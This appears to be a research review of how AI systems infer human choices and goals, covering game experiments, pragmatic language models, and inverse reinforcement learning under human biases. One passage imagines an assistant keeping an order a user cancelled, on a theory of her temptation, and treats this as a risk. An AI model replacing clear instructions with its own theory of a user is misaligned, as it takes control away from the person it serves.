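Some games allow a more direct comparison, because people and models have to anticipate similar opponents. In a guessing game, or beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others reason this way and pick 33, the best guess is about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the game's equilibrium. Economists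 call a player who does no such reasoning level 0, one who takes a single step level 1, and so on.

Most people stop after a few steps of reasoning. In Nagel's 1995 experiments, which used fractions of one-half and two-thirds, nobody picked 0 and only 6% picked a number below 10. A player who expects everyone else to follow the theory will therefore guess too low and lose.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five language models play 16 scenarios from earlier experiments with people. The models were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. According to HSE University, where several of the researchers work, the prompts described the opponents, who ranged from first-year economics students to academic conference attendees. The models consistently played in a more sophisticated way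 than the original participants. The researchers conclude that models tend to assume more sophistication in their opponents than human players do.

The winning number is a better standard for judging a model's guesses than people's average guess, because a model overestimates how rationally people play only if it guesses below the winning number. In one earlier experiment, groups of 18 students guessed 29 on average. If the winning number were two-thirds of that average, it would be about 19, so a model that guessed 19 would be right even though its guess was well below the average student's.

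Guesses also depend on how well the player reasons. With only two players and a fraction below 1, the lower number always wins, because the target is below the midpoint between the two guesses. Picking 0 therefore cannot lose. All five models missed this, as most people do. Some of a model's guesses may thus reflect its own limited reasoning. Researchers could separate this from its view of its opponents by asking it to predict their average guess.

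Other studies found much less sophisticated play. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), model-based agents played against one another and reasoned at levels 0 to 1, lower than in earlier experiments with people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the human players expected rationality from models, but ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50 in a three-player game with a fraction of two-thirds. These results show that language models don't always play as if they expect rational opponents. They don't directly contradict the results of Alekseenko and colleagues, because the models were older and the agents in the first study faced other models instead of people.

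### Do newer models choose more like people?

Liu and colleagues found that more capable models predicted that people's choices would follow expected value more closely. The models' own choices showed the same trend. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the higher expected value, almost the same as the 0.94 for its predictions about people.

Bini and colleagues found the opposite trend in questions about preferences. One pair of questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for sure and an even chance of another $1,000, and most people take the $500. In the second, a person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000, and most people gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts, so someone who cares only about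 those amounts should answer them the same way.

On six similar questions, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the more advanced models answered less like people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten of these correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right.

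The trends may differ partly because Kahneman and Tversky's questions are famous, and a model could have learned from books and articles how most people answer them. Few of the 9,831 gambles have been discussed anywhere. The prompts may also matter, since Liu and colleagues told the models to maximise dollars. Researchers could test whether familiarity matters by writing new questions of the same kind, and whether the prompts matter by removing the stated goal.

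These results come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Bini and colleagues measured the models' own choices, not their predictions of what people would choose. Giving the gambles to current models, with and without the stated goal, would show whether the more human-like choices extend to predictions about others.

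## Where a shared assumption helps an assistant understand a request

A model that assumes people are more rational than they are will mispredict their gambles, but the same assumption can help it understand what they say. People expect listeners to treat them as sensible, and they choose their words accordingly. Someone walking towards a door with a box in each hand can ask a colleague to hold "that door" without saying which one. The colleague finds the right door by assuming that the request serves the speaker's aim. An assistant that makes the same assumption can infer more of what its users mean than they literally say.

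In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, informative and brief, and use that expectation to infer what speakers mean. Linguists call such inferences pragmatic. In 2012, Frank and Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act framework, which represents these inferences as an inverse model in which the observed choice is the speaker's choice of words.

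### What "blue" means when "circle" was available

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain it with a simple game. The objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose the speaker says "blue".

A literal listener rules out every object the word doesn't describe, which leaves the blue square and the blue circle, each with a probability of 0.5.

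A pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose this word over the others, which requires a forward model of the speaker. If all four words are equally easy to say, the model is

P(w | o) = L(o | w)^b / Σ_v L(o | v)^b

where L(o | w) is the probability a literal listener gives object o after hearing word w, the sum runs over the four words, and b is the rationality parameter. This is the noisy-rational rule again, with words as the options and the logarithm of L as their utility.

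Take b = 1. For a speaker who means the blue circle, "circle" gives a literal listener a probability of 1 and "blue" gives 0.5, so the speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. For a speaker who means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so the speaker says each half the time. If all three objects were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

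The listener now favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The shift is small because a speaker with b at 1 often picks the worse word. The probability of the square is 0.94 with b at 5, and 0.5 with b at 0, the same as under a literal reading.

Context can outweigh this inference. If the blue circle was more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square before the speaker said "blue", it is still the better guess afterward.

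### When only one side makes the assumption

The extra information is there only if speakers choose words in the way the listener assumes. An extreme version of the game makes the cost of a mismatch easy to see. One speaker says any true word at random, and another always picks a word that gives a literal listener the best chance. The pragmatic listener assumes the second kind of speaker. With the three objects equally likely, these are the shares of correct guesses:

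| Speaker | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Says any true word | 67% | 67% |
| Always picks a most informative word | 83% | 100% |

When the speaker chooses words carefully, a literal listener is right 83% of the time, while a pragmatic listener, who assumes that care, is right 100% of the time. When the speaker chooses words at random, the pragmatic listener is no more accurate than the literal one and is overconfident. After hearing "blue" from a random speaker, the pragmatic listener is certain that it refers to the square and is wrong half the time. The literal listener is wrong just as often but knows that the word was ambiguous and could ask.

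Real listeners may also be unsure what words mean. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated a similar game with neural networks that had learned the words for colours and shapes imperfectly. Making the speaker more explicit improved accuracy much more than making the listener pragmatic. With a concise speaker who relied on the listener to reason, a literal listener found the right picture 80.5% of the time and a pragmatic one 81.2%. With a more explicit speaker, the figures were 85.5% and 85.6%.

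Pragmatic reasoning mattered more while the networks were learning the words. Networks that learned from the concise speaker later reached 79.1% if they were literal listeners throughout and 83.2% if they were pragmatic throughout. This may be relevant to language models, which learn from text that people wrote for readers who could fill in the gaps.

### Actions as messages

People also communicate through their actions. Ho and Griffiths describe experiments in which people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. A standard learning algorithm estimated the tiles' values better from people's moves when they were showing an observer which tiles were safe than when they were only trying to score.

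In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is simply pursuing a goal or picking actions that teach the robot about it. They call the first kind of human literal and the second pedagogic, and they label robots by which kind of human they assume. "Literal" has a weaker meaning here than in the word game, because even the literal robot uses a noisy-rational model to infer what the person wants.

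In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and must learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot sees someone on the pavement, a literal robot that started from even odds now assigns a probability of two-thirds to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is forbidden, even if the person was only walking home and not trying to teach it anything.

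Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is the worse one in any game where human and robot share a payoff. A pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot does best, because that robot is the best response to that human. A pedagogic human with a literal robot comes next. This pair does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot, because the pedagogic human has adapted to the literal robot. A literal human with a pedagogic robot comes last, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The proof allows ties, and the table above contains one.

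They then used data from 60 people who had walked through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, which made eight possible sets of rules. Some participants only tried to score points. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

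One reason is that not everyone taught the way the model predicted. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people trying to teach better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. An assistant therefore has good reason to assume that people's actions serve their aims, but much less reason to treat every action as a carefully designed message.

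### Following instructions by inferring plans

An assistant can often check its reading of a request against what the person is doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built one that does this, called CLIPS, in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, follows it with some random error, and mentions a few of its steps aloud. For each possible goal, it computes such plans and checks how well they predict the person's actions. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to describe part of each plan in the words they used. CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to combine these likelihoods, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

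In a puzzle with locked doors, the person asks for a red key, and there are three. CLIPS fetches the one that opens the way to the gem the person is heading for. In another puzzle, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS brings both. In a simulated household, the person sets out three plates and asks for forks and knives, so the assistant has to infer that they need three of each.

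These are the average results for 30 door puzzles. The last column shows how much of the help each method chose was optimal:

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Plan inference from words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Plan inference from actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Literal reading, carried out efficiently | not applicable | 0.65 |
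| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The words-only method and the literal reader received the same instruction, but the words-only method assumed that the words came from a plan, which raised precision from 0.65 to 0.90. CLIPS's judgments also correlated with those of 100 human participants, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help.

The test was favourable to CLIPS in that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, and the simulated partner followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The results show how much an assistant can gain when people speak sensibly, but not how often they do. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, is also a poor guide to what current models can do.

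### Recent language models

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that many language models fall back on literal readings when meaning depends on context, and *PragReST* (2026) cites several studies in which models struggled with pragmatic inference. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025) builds Grice's norms into agents to help them with unclear instructions.

Newer models can do well on at least some tasks. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, and the natural assumption was that it matched the previous structure. Without any examples, GPT 5.1 made this inference in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8% when the speaker was "Pragmatic Pia", who left out only what the builder could infer.

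"Literal Lisa" sometimes left out information that the builder needed, and the usual inference was right for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. The models reported less confidence in what they had built from those instructions. In a second experiment, they could ask a question, which subtracted 5 points from their score. A correct structure added 10 points and a wrong one subtracted 10. Asking a question that settles the matter therefore earns a net 5 points. Guessing earns 10 with Pia but loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, so a good builder should guess with Pia and ask Lisa. The models did not adapt efficiently. They either asked too much regardless of the speaker or guessed when they should have asked.

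Communication also depends on whether people expect a machine to choose its words sensibly. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, cite a finding that people read an ambiguous message less pragmatically if they think it comes from ChatGPT rather than a person. In their experiment, 114 participants monitored four simulated drones for problems. One voice assistant described problems in full, which took 1.5 to 3 times as long. The other left out what participants could supply from an earlier briefing, for example by saying "battery low" without naming the drone. Participants understood the short alerts almost as reliably and detected more problems overall with them. However, the researchers controlled the briefings, so the assistant had better information about what its listeners knew than an everyday assistant would.

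### Human expectations and human behaviour

Liu and colleagues propose training separate models for alignment with human expectations and alignment with human behaviour. A model aligned with expectations should drop human habits such as doing worse work to save effort. A model built to simulate people, for instance as mock participants in a study, should keep them. Otherwise, they warn, its choices may mislead researchers and policymakers about real people.

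The proposal is right that these aims conflict, but "alignment with human expectations" can mean two things. An assistant can behave as people expect an assistant to behave, or it can expect other people to be as rational as people think they are. Saving effort concerns the assistant's own behaviour. A pharmacist who never misses a dose can still know how often patients do, and a careful assistant can likewise accurately judge how careless its users are.

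Separate models also work better for separate products than for a single assistant, because an assistant may need to interpret a request and predict what the user will do next in the same conversation.

### Three jobs in one request

"Understanding people" includes at least grasping what someone means, predicting what they will do, and judging what serves them. Suppose an assistant now places orders for Alice, who still chooses eggplant a day ahead but turkey and cake at the counter. It has two orders for the next day, her eggplant box and a sandwich platter for a meeting of twelve. Alice writes, "Cancel tomorrow's sandwich order, I'll get something at the counter."

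Alice's message could refer to either order, but buying something at the counter is a sensible reason to cancel one person's lunch and a poor reason to cancel food for twelve. An assistant that expects Alice to make sense will cancel the single lunch. The communication argument applies here because Alice wrote a short message expecting its reader to work out which order she meant.

The canteen wants to know how many turkey boxes to make. An assistant that assumes Alice will act on the preference in her advance orders will wrongly predict that she buys eggplant, as her record at the counter shows. Alice may make the same mistake about herself. Participants in Fedyk's laboratory experiment expected no present bias in themselves. If Alice sincerely intends to buy eggplant, the assistant could understand her intention and still be wrong about what she will buy.

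A model that predicts people's actions well can still lead to poor inferences about their goals. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals and nine observed actions. People with the first goal did A twice and B once, and people with the second did B twice and C four times. A forward model that matches these frequencies exactly makes B equally likely under either goal. If the observer also considers the goals equally common, each still has a probability of one-half after B. A less accurate model, in which people with the second goal do B two-thirds of the time, gives that goal a probability of two-thirds after B, which is correct because two of the three Bs came from people with the second goal. The accurate model did worse because the observer's prior was wrong, and the other model's error happened to cancel that mistake.

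Even if the assistant knows that Alice means the box and will buy turkey and cake, it does not know whether buying them is good for her. She may regret the cake every time, or she may value deciding on the day. Her two sets of orders conflict, and the assistant cannot tell from her message or an accurate forecast which of them, if either, reflects her interests.

An assistant therefore has reason to share the human assumption that others act rationally when it works out which order to cancel. This doesn't justify predicting that Alice will buy eggplant, or concluding that turkey and cake serve her well because she chose them.

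### Slips, biases and the risk of overriding people

The assumption can cause trouble even in understanding what someone means, because people make slips. *Colors in Context* (2017), which applies the Rational Speech Act framework to descriptions of colours, notes that the more reliably a listener expects a speaker to pick the best words, the more the listener will treat a departure from them as a signal. If a speaker means the blue circle but carelessly says "blue", the listener gives the wrong object a probability of 0.6 with b at 1 and 0.94 with b at 5.

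However, a listener also needs to assume some rationality to notice a slip. Suppose Alice asks for a restaurant table on Tuesday for a birthday dinner, but her calendar lists the birthday on Thursday. An assistant would find the request odd only if it expected the request to serve an aim. CLIPS brings the second red key for a similar reason. An assistant can expect people to have sensible aims while allowing for plenty of noise in their wording, and ask when a mistake would have serious consequences. The block-building results suggest that language models still have trouble judging when to ask.

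A harder problem is that treating users as biased risks overriding them. Knowing Alice's record at the counter, an assistant might decide that she cancelled her eggplant order out of temptation, and keep the order. It would then be replacing a clear instruction with a theory about her. Her advance orders are evidence that she sometimes wants eggplant, but they do not show that the assistant should follow that preference over her cancellation. With a flexible enough theory of her biases, an assistant could explain away almost any instruction.

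This gives the assistant a good reason to do as Alice asks, but not to believe that she is unbiased. It can predict that she will choose the cake, cancel the box anyway, and offer to remind her of her usual order before lunch. Ho and Griffiths suggest that assistive robots might help people use their limited time and attention better by changing the settings in which they make decisions. Doing so also requires a view of what counts as a better decision, which Alice can supply if the assistant asks her in advance.

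An assistant can also override Alice by assuming that she has no biases. If it took what she buys at the counter as her settled preference, it might start ordering turkey and cake a day ahead, even though she would choose eggplant if she ordered that early.

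## Where a shared assumption misleads a system that infers goals

An assistant that is unsure what Alice wants can ask her, but many systems have to infer people's goals from behaviour alone. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's actions and infers a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. This is the inference from Alice's lunch to her tastes, applied to long sequences of actions. Researchers typically use the noisy-rational model for it. When people have systematic biases, a system built this way can become almost certain of the reverse of their real preference, as can an observer who sees only Alice's orders at the counter.

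### A snack on the desk

Every afternoon, an office worker called Omar eats either the biscuits on his desk or some fruit from the kitchen. He takes the biscuits 80% of the time. With two options and the rationality parameter b at 1, the noisy-rational rule makes the difference in utility equal to the log-odds of the choice, so an observer who allows only for noise calculates

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

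and concludes that Omar values the biscuits 1.39 more than the fruit.

Now suppose that food within reach tempts Omar, and this adds 2 to the log-odds. If d is his own preference for the biscuits and t is the temptation, then d + t = 1.39, so d is −0.61, which means Omar prefers the fruit. If both snacks were in the kitchen, he would take the biscuits only 35% of the time.

Watching him for longer makes the error worse. Suppose the observer considers two possibilities, that Omar prefers the biscuits by 1.39 or the fruit by 0.61, and starts from even odds:

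| Afternoons observed | Afternoons with biscuits | Probability given to a preference for biscuits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 89% |
| 10 | 8 | 98.6% |
| 20 | 16 | 99.98% |

Random noise has the opposite effect. If Omar felt no temptation but chose erratically, he would still take the biscuits on some afternoons. Seeing one such afternoon would raise the observer's probability that he prefers biscuits from 50% to 69%, but after 20 afternoons with seven biscuit days, it would be below 0.01%. An observer who misjudged the noise would still infer that Omar prefers the fruit, but by the wrong amount (0.12 instead of 0.61 if they thought b was 5).

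The observer could not detect the temptation from what happens at the desk, because the wrong model correctly predicts that Omar takes biscuits on 80% of afternoons. The error appears only when the setting changes, for instance when a system that has learned his supposed preference orders his snacks in advance. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

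An observer can also make the reverse mistake. If Omar really does prefer biscuits, someone who assumes a temptation of 2 will wrongly conclude that he prefers fruit. His choices at the desk depend only on the sum of d and t, so an observer who isn't sure whether t is 0 or 2 could watch him there for years without finding out.

### Gym contracts and long sessions

Gym memberships show how wrong such an inference can be about real people. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied three years of contracts and attendance records for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, a standard monthly membership cost $85 and a ten-visit pass cost $100, so the membership saved money only for someone who went more than 8.5 times a month, about twice a week. An observer who assumed that members had correctly predicted their own attendance would infer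 that they went at least that often.

Members who paid more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. About 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit. They lost an average of about $600 out of $1,400 over a whole membership. When asked, members predicted 9.5 visits a month, but they made 4.17.

An observer who treats each choice as rational will draw conflicting conclusions about a gym member. The contract suggests that the member values exercise highly, while the attendance record suggests that they don't much care for it. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that members are overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency. Some may have bought a monthly contract to encourage themselves to go, since each visit would then be free, but that would not explain why they overestimated how often they would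 go. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings. An overconfident member strongly wants to exercise, but one who gave in to a salesman may not, and a system that saw only their records could not tell them apart.

Companies that run online platforms face a similar problem when they treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyse it with a mathematical model, without data from real users. The user in the model has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Each post or video has an average value v to the reflective side, which wants to continue after each item with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive side goes on to the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective side wants. Time spent elsewhere is worth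 W per item. For a user who visits, the average results are

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The user looks at five items on average and gains 5. The platform then changes its content, and the average session doubles to ten items. If the new content holds the reflective side's interest for longer, with q at 0.9, the user's gain doubles to 10. But if the new content is only harder to stop looking at, with p at 5/6, the gain falls to zero. The platform records an average of ten items per session in both cases.

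If p rises any further, the reflective side will foresee that a visit is not worth it and stay away. A company that measured satisfaction by session length would see apparent satisfaction improve steadily until its users suddenly left.

### Simulated people with known goals

Attendance records and session lengths don't show what people wanted, so researchers can't use them alone to score inferences about goals. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people and chose their goals and biases. Each simulated person moved through a random environment with ten states and had one of 64 possible reward functions. Some planned rationally, and others had a single bias, such as being short-sighted, being too optimistic or weighing losses differently from gains.

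An observer program used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from up to 30 steps of behaviour. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so a lower score is better. When the program treated biased people as merely noisy, it scored worse than it would have by ignoring their behaviour and keeping its prior.

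In Omar's case, the observer starts with even odds, which give a log loss of 0.69. After ten afternoons, the observer assigns the truth a probability of only 1.4%, a log loss of 4.2.

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes that the person's only errors are random concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

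More surprisingly, they found that a bias can make someone's goals *easier* to infer if the observer knows about it. They simulated a driver in traffic who might care more or less about speed, with four possible settings. Planning seven steps ahead, the driver merged between two other cars under every setting, so the manoeuvre revealed almost nothing. When planning only three or five steps ahead, the driver overtook by going off the road if speed mattered enough and merged otherwise. This table converts the published log losses into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the observer gave to the true setting, where a pure guess would give 25%:

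| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Noise can be informative for the same reason. Someone who always takes the better candy will take one worth 3 over one worth 1 every time, and will also take one worth 2 over one worth 1 every time. A noisy chooser with b at 1 makes these choices 88% and 73% of the time, respectively, so an observer who knows b can work out from these rates how strong each preference is.

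In the small random environments, every type of bias except the one in weighing gains and losses made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour when set to at least one strength. Many other strengths made inference harder. An observer also needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

An observer can avoid the worst errors without knowing the exact strength of a bias. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed only noise. If Omar's observer allowed for a temptation of 1.5 instead of 2, the estimate of his preference would be −0.11, which is too small but in the right direction. Allowing for a temptation of 1 would give 0.39, which is still in the wrong direction but closer to the truth than 1.39.

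### How accurate the forward model has to be

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. However accurate a forward model is, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as it predicts in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is highly contrived, because their behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

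For the encouraging result, they assume that choices change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. The technical name for this condition is strong log-concavity. Under it,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average gap between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts for someone with the same true reward. Hong and colleagues measure the gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The positive constant c measures how sharply the log probabilities curve as the reward changes.

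The same is true of Omar's case, since the error in his inferred preference equals the temptation that the observer left out. Missing a temptation of 0.2 would shift the estimate by only 0.2, which could reverse the order of two snacks only if Omar hardly cared which one he ate. Missing a temptation of 2 is a large error in the model, so the bound allows a large error in the inferred preference.

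An observer also can't use the bound as a warning, because calculating D requires the person's true reward. For Omar, D is 0.42. An observer who believed he preferred biscuits by 1.39 would calculate D as zero, because the model's predictions would then match his choices exactly.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Players tended to account poorly for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players. As they mixed more of this imitation into a forward model of near-perfect play, the inferred location became steadily more accurate.

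This is encouraging, but each mixture moved the model directly towards the behaviour it had to explain. Researchers who improve a model of people usually correct one error and leave others in place. When two mistakes cancel out, as in Milli and Dragan's example, correcting only one can make an inference worse.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the forward model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The disagreement may partly reflect how researchers measure error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two reward functions can be very different even when this kind of distance is small,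 and similar even when it is large. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more robust measures exist. The choice of measure matters little when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but it could matter a great deal for something as complex as a person's values. The tests by Hong and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect better models to help with inferring simple goals, but much weaker reason to expect this for complex ones.

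### Do people make the same mistake?

Researchers programmed the observers in these simulations to assume only noise. Evans and colleagues provide evidence that people also look for other explanations. Their study shows someone walking through a small map to find lunch. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop.

The forward model allows for noise, false beliefs about which places are open, and hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is discounted to $55. But the agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. Each restaurant provides one reward on arrival and another a step later, so nearby donuts can tempt even someone who values the cafe more overall.

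On one walk, the person takes the shortest route toward the cafe, which passes a donut shop, and goes into the donut shop instead. The model infers that the person either chooses very erratically or prefers the cafe and did not foresee the temptation. In the second case, the preference must be modest, since someone who liked the cafe much more would have kept walking. On another walk, the person takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop, as someone who foresaw the temptation might.

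Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same walks. In their first experiment, 120 participants who had already seen the person go to the cafe twice rated four explanations. They gave the highest ratings to the person giving in to temptation on the direct route and avoiding it on the longer one. In the second experiment, 31 people wrote explanations for the direct route and 40 for the longer one, without seeing any earlier walks. They offered a wider range of reasons, such as the person not knowing about the nearer donut shop, or setting out for the noodle shop and finding it closed. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences ranked higher than those based on temptation.

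The third experiment is closest to Omar's case. Fifty participants saw three walks, two ending at the donut shop and one, by the longer route, at the cafe. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of participants thought the person preferred it. A version of the model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the long detour as noise.

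Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points for that result, but with 50 people it should be about 14, because 7 points is only about one standard error. The data therefore don't show that most people would choose the cafe, and guessing would also have produced a nearly even split. Still, if participants had simply counted meals, nearly all of them would have chosen donuts.

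Folk theory of mind thus includes more than the assumption that others act rationally with some random error, and people do not always assume that someone prefers what they choose most often. Fedyk's laboratory participants likewise expected other people to be biased, but underestimated how biased those people were. An observer who underestimates temptation can still get Omar's preference backwards.

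People also need some sign of a bias. Evans and colleagues' participants could see the detour, the donut shop on the route or the earlier visits to the cafe. Someone passing Omar's desk sees him eating biscuits but has no such clue.

None of this shows what a language model would infer. The 47 candy and shock choices gave no opportunity for bias, so a model could agree with people about them and still treat the detour as noise.

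### Any behaviour fits any goal

Even a rich theory of bias has to assume which choices are the biased ones. Suppose the observer learns that when Omar orders his snack a day ahead, he asks for biscuits only 35% of the time. This seems to settle that he prefers fruit. But advance orders could have a distortion of their own, s, which gives two equations with three unknowns:

at the desk: d + t = 1.39

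a day ahead: d + s = −0.61

Two accounts predict the same orders. In the first, s is zero, and Omar prefers fruit but the biscuits on his desk tempt him. In the second, t is zero and he prefers biscuits, but s is −2, perhaps because he orders fruit to impress his colleagues.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Omar might want nothing and act purely from fixed habits, he might be perfectly rational and want exactly what he does, or he might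 want the opposite of everything he does and always choose the worst way to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations, which scientists often use to reject absurd ones, does not help to reject these three absurd accounts. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that already describes Omar's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three.

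An account that people would find reasonable needs much more information than an absurd one, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs would therefore favour the absurd accounts. It also couldn't distinguish a reasonable account from one in which both the goals and the planner are reversed, since the reversal adds almost nothing to the program's length.

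Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The proof that any reward function fits any behaviour takes two lines. The results about short programs depend on a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition here. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable accounts are more complex, and their support for this is mostly qualitative.

The basic result shows that a system cannot learn goals from behaviour without normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that observation can't supply. It would therefore be unfair to criticise a system merely for assuming something about how rational people are, but some assumptions are better than others. Assuming that people depart from rationality only through noise is itself a strong normative assumption, because it sets both t and s to zero. A system that assumed this would have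 to conclude that Omar had one preference at his desk and the opposite one a day earlier.

The other studies make such assumptions too. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value of a meal as the person's true preference. Kleinberg and colleagues give priority to the user's reflective side, so someone who truly wanted to spend the evening watching silly videos would count as having lost control. Chan and colleagues avoided the problem only because they chose their simulated people's goals themselves.

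### Are people's judgements the standard?

People often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, since behaviour alone could not have led them to the same conclusions. This suggests a stronger defence of systems that agree with people, which is that a person's "true goals" may just be the goals people would attribute to them after careful reflection. Agreement with people would then help make an inference correct. Armstrong and Mindermann come close to this view when they define a reasonable account as one "compatible with human judgements about rationality".

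The view has some merit because nobody can measure goals independently of all human judgement. If a system concluded that Omar secretly wanted to go hungry, while he and everyone who knew him disagreed, its conclusion would be hard to justify. Evans and colleagues used human judges on the related assumption that people are experts at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

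But the defence depends on what people judge after reflection, and most of the evidence that models agree with people concerns first impressions. Omar's colleagues might say that he loves biscuits, then change their minds when they see his advance orders and hear that he regrets what he eats most afternoons. On this view, their later judgement sets the standard, so a language model that matched their earlier one would be wrong too.

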